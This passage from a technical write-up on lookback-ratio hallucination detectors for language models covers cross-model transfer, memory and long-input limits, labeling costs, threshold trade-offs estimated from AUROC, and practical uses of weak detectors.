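| Llama-2-13B | 79.8 | 72.7 |

The loss is one point for the smaller model and seven for the larger one. The 2,700 answers include 450 written by the reading model itself, so the loss on other models' text alone may be greater. Chen and colleagues suggest that the 13B model's measure of stored knowledge works less well on text by other models. Lookback detectors don't use that measure, so these figures are only a loose guide to their loss.

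If a second model reads the answers, it can stay the same when the model that writes them changes, so the classifier's coefficients still match the right attention heads. But the new writing model may make different kinds of errors, and the second model has to process every prompt and answer in full, which takes extra computation.

### Memory

When Llama-2-7B-chat writes 200 tokens in response to a 4,000-token prompt, its 1,024 heads compute about 819 million attention weights on prompt tokens (1,024 × 4,000 × 200). Storing these weights takes 1.6 GB at two bytes each, while the 204,800 lookback ratios for the same answer take only 0.4 MB.

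A detector can compute the ratios during generation, so it never has to store all 819 million weights at once. At each step it reduces about four million weights (8 MB) to 1,024 ratios, then discards the weights. This matters most for training data, because 1,000 answers of this length would take up 1.6 TB as weights and 0.4 GB as ratios.

Processing a finished answer in one go can take far more memory. When asked for attention weights, Transformers returns a matrix for every head with a row and a column for each token, as Hugging Face documents. For the 4,200 tokens in this example, that is 18 billion weights, or 36 GB. Most of them describe how prompt tokens attend to prompt tokens, which the lookback ratio doesn't use. To avoid storing them, the software can process the prompt with the fast version, then the answer with the basic one.

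### Long inputs

Full attention matrices grow with the square of the text's length, which limits some detectors. In Chen and colleagues' TRIVIA+ benchmark, contexts average 9,300 characters and the longest is 94,000. ReDeEP, which is not a lookback detector, keeps the full matrices. With Llama-2-7B as the reader, 14% of the 645 test responses didn't fit in the graphics card's 95 GB of memory, and with Llama-2-13B, 22% didn't fit. At roughly four characters per token, the longest context would need about 1.1 TB with Llama-2-7B.

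Chen and colleagues gave an uninformative score of 0.5 to responses that didn't fit in memory. ReDeEP's AUROC on the whole test set was 59 with the smaller model and 60 with the larger one. They call the memory requirement a structural limitation of attention-based detection, but it applies only to detectors that store full attention matrices. A lookback detector can process the same text with much less memory.

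Some models are also limited by *sliding-window attention*, in which a head can attend only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. (This window is separate from the eight-token windows that a detector judges.) If the text is longer than the window, attention to the whole passage can't be measured. Matys and colleagues restricted their inputs to 4,096 tokens because some of their models use this mechanism.

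The standard ratio would be misleading beyond that point. Suppose a head can attend to the last 4,096 tokens, the prompt has 6,000 tokens and the model has generated 200. The head can attend to only 3,896 prompt tokens. If it spreads its weight evenly over all the tokens it can reach, its ratio is 0.39 instead of the 0.5 that uniform attention should give, because the formula still divides by all 6,000 prompt tokens. Dividing by only the 3,896 reachable prompt tokens would correct this. But the head still can't attend to the start of the passage, even though earlier layers may have carried facts from there to later positions.

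Long passages also seem to be harder for detectors that don't use attention. On TRIVIA+, six such detectors had F1 scores 0.09 to 0.23 lower on contexts over 5,000 characters than on those under 1,000. Part of this drop arises because F1 depends on the share of unsupported answers, which was 40% in the short cases and 28% in the long ones. Flagging every answer would have scored 0.57 on the short cases and 0.44 on the long ones.

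### Labels

Chuang and colleagues say that Lookback Lens needs about 1,000 to 2,000 annotated examples. A new model needs its own set, unless the user accepts the losses of a mapping between models. GPT-4o's labels for the original detector were cheap:

| Dataset | Responses | Approximate cost | Cost per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 1,000 | $8 | 0.8 cents |
| CNN/DM | 1,000 | $12 | 1.2 cents |
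| Natural Questions | 2,655 | $16 | 0.6 cents |

Human labels take much more work. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds for TRIVIA+ and collected up to six votes per sample. After training, a single annotator was correct about 77% of the time, and two annotators who agreed were correct 89% of the time.

Labels from a language model may be less reliable on long or difficult documents. A commercial model's verdicts on TRIVIA+ matched the final human labels in 74.9% of cases, whereas Chuang and colleagues found 94% to 97% agreement in their small checks. TRIVIA+ is a harder test, partly because its questions were selected for answers that overlapped little with the reference answer. Anyone who labels such documents with a model should still check a sample by hand.

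Mistakes in the training labels had little effect on scores in this benchmark. A fine-tuned Mistral-7B detector reached an F1 of 66.3 when trained on human labels and 64.3 when trained on the commercial model's labels. Mistakes in the test labels had a larger effect. A language model judge given three worked examples scored 92.9 against the commercial model's labels but only 69.2 against the human ones, probably because the judge made many of the same errors as the commercial model's labels.

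Chuang et al. and Matys et al. used GPT-4o to label both the training and test data for their detectors, so some of the measured performance may come from predicting GPT-4o's mistakes. Labeling a few hundred test examples by hand would show how much.

### Choosing a threshold

A detector that raises warnings needs a threshold. At the default, a probability of one half, Lookback Lens flagged almost nothing on RAGTruth. A better method is to decide how many false alarms are acceptable and set the threshold accordingly.

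We can estimate the result from the AUROC if we assume that the detector's scores follow normal distributions with equal variance for supported and unsupported windows. Let higher scores mean greater suspicion, and let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}).$$

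For an AUROC of 0.66, about what Lookback Lens scored on eight-token windows in the original transfer tests, $d$ is 0.58. To flag 10% of supported windows, the threshold has to be 1.28 standard deviations above their average. The share of unsupported windows above the same threshold is

$$1 - \Phi(1.28 - 0.58) \approx 0.24.$$

Suppose 5% of windows are unsupported. Out of 1,000 windows, 50 are unsupported and the detector flags 12 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 supported ones. Only 12 of the 107 flags are right, or about 11%, and the detector misses the other 38 unsupported windows. Other thresholds give different trade-offs:

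| Supported windows flagged | Unsupported windows caught | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 13% |
| 10% | 24% | 11% |
| 20% | 40% | 9% |

This detector is not a reliable alarm at any threshold. Even at an AUROC of 0.85, the figure for marked spans, a threshold that flags 10% of supported text would catch 57% of unsupported text, and 23% of the flags would be correct.

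The 5% matches the share of unsupported tokens in RAGTruth's question answering task. The share of unsupported windows is usually higher, because a six-token error can overlap 13 different eight-token windows. If 10% of windows were unsupported, 21% of the flags would be correct. If a better model made fewer errors and only 1% of windows were unsupported, about 2% of the flags would be correct.

Assuming a normal distribution may also overstate detection at low false-alarm rates. In the caption study by Zheng and colleagues, position alone had an AUROC of 70.7 on LLaVA. At that AUROC, the formula predicts that flagging 5% of real objects would catch 19% of invented ones, but it caught only 4.3%. Users should therefore measure the trade-off on labelled text from the intended application. If 5% of windows are unsupported, finding 100 unsupported ones requires labelling about 2,000 windows.

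A detector is more likely to raise a false alarm somewhere in a whole answer than in any single window. A 200-token answer contains 25 separate eight-token windows. If each had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, 93% of fully supported answers would receive at least one. Windows from the same answer tend to have similar scores, so the real figure is probably lower, but still far above 10%.

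### Uses for a weak detector

A detector with an AUROC of 0.66 can still help a reviewer decide which text to check first. In the example with 1,000 windows, a randomly chosen window has a 5% chance of being unsupported, and a flagged one has an 11% chance. A reviewer with time for about 100 windows would find about twice as many errors by starting with the flagged ones as by choosing at random.

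A language model could also do the second check. On TRIVIA+, Claude Sonnet 3.5 with a simple prompt caught 82% of the unsupported answers, and 60% of the answers it flagged were unsupported, so it wrongly flagged about 29% of the supported answers. The table applies these rates to the 1,000 windows, assuming they also hold for short windows and that the two detectors make independent errors.

| Procedure | Windows the language model checks | Errors found, out of 50 | False alarms |
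|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 1,000 | 41 | 275 |
| Lookback detector, then language model | 107 | 10 | 27 |

The lookback detector cuts the checking by almost nine-tenths, but it misses three-quarters of the errors that the language model would have found. This is worthwhile only if checking everything is too slow or too expensive. At the prices Chuang and colleagues paid, GPT-4o can check a whole response for about a cent. A lookback detector makes more sense if the check has to happen while the model is writing, or if the text can't be sent to another company.

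Comparing several versions of the same text avoids the need for a threshold. In the guided decoding by Chuang and colleagues, the detector only had to pick the best of eight continuations, so neither the rarity of errors nor a badly placed cut-off mattered. Guided decoding took 20 to 30 seconds per example with the 7B model, and it can't help when all eight continuations are wrong. Vectara's entailment model is an alternative for anyone without access to attention weights, since it needs only the text. It did about as well on XSum, with 59.0% acceptable summaries against 58.6% for Lookback Lens.

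Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested using the detector to stop the model when an error becomes likely, so that the user receives only the text up to that point. They varied the threshold and measured how the error rate of the delivered text changed with the share of text delivered. Averaged over this range, LEMON's error score was 8.9, compared with 12.3 for token probabilities. A lookback detector with an AUROC of 0.66 would be poorly suited to this use, because a single false alarm cuts off a correct answer.
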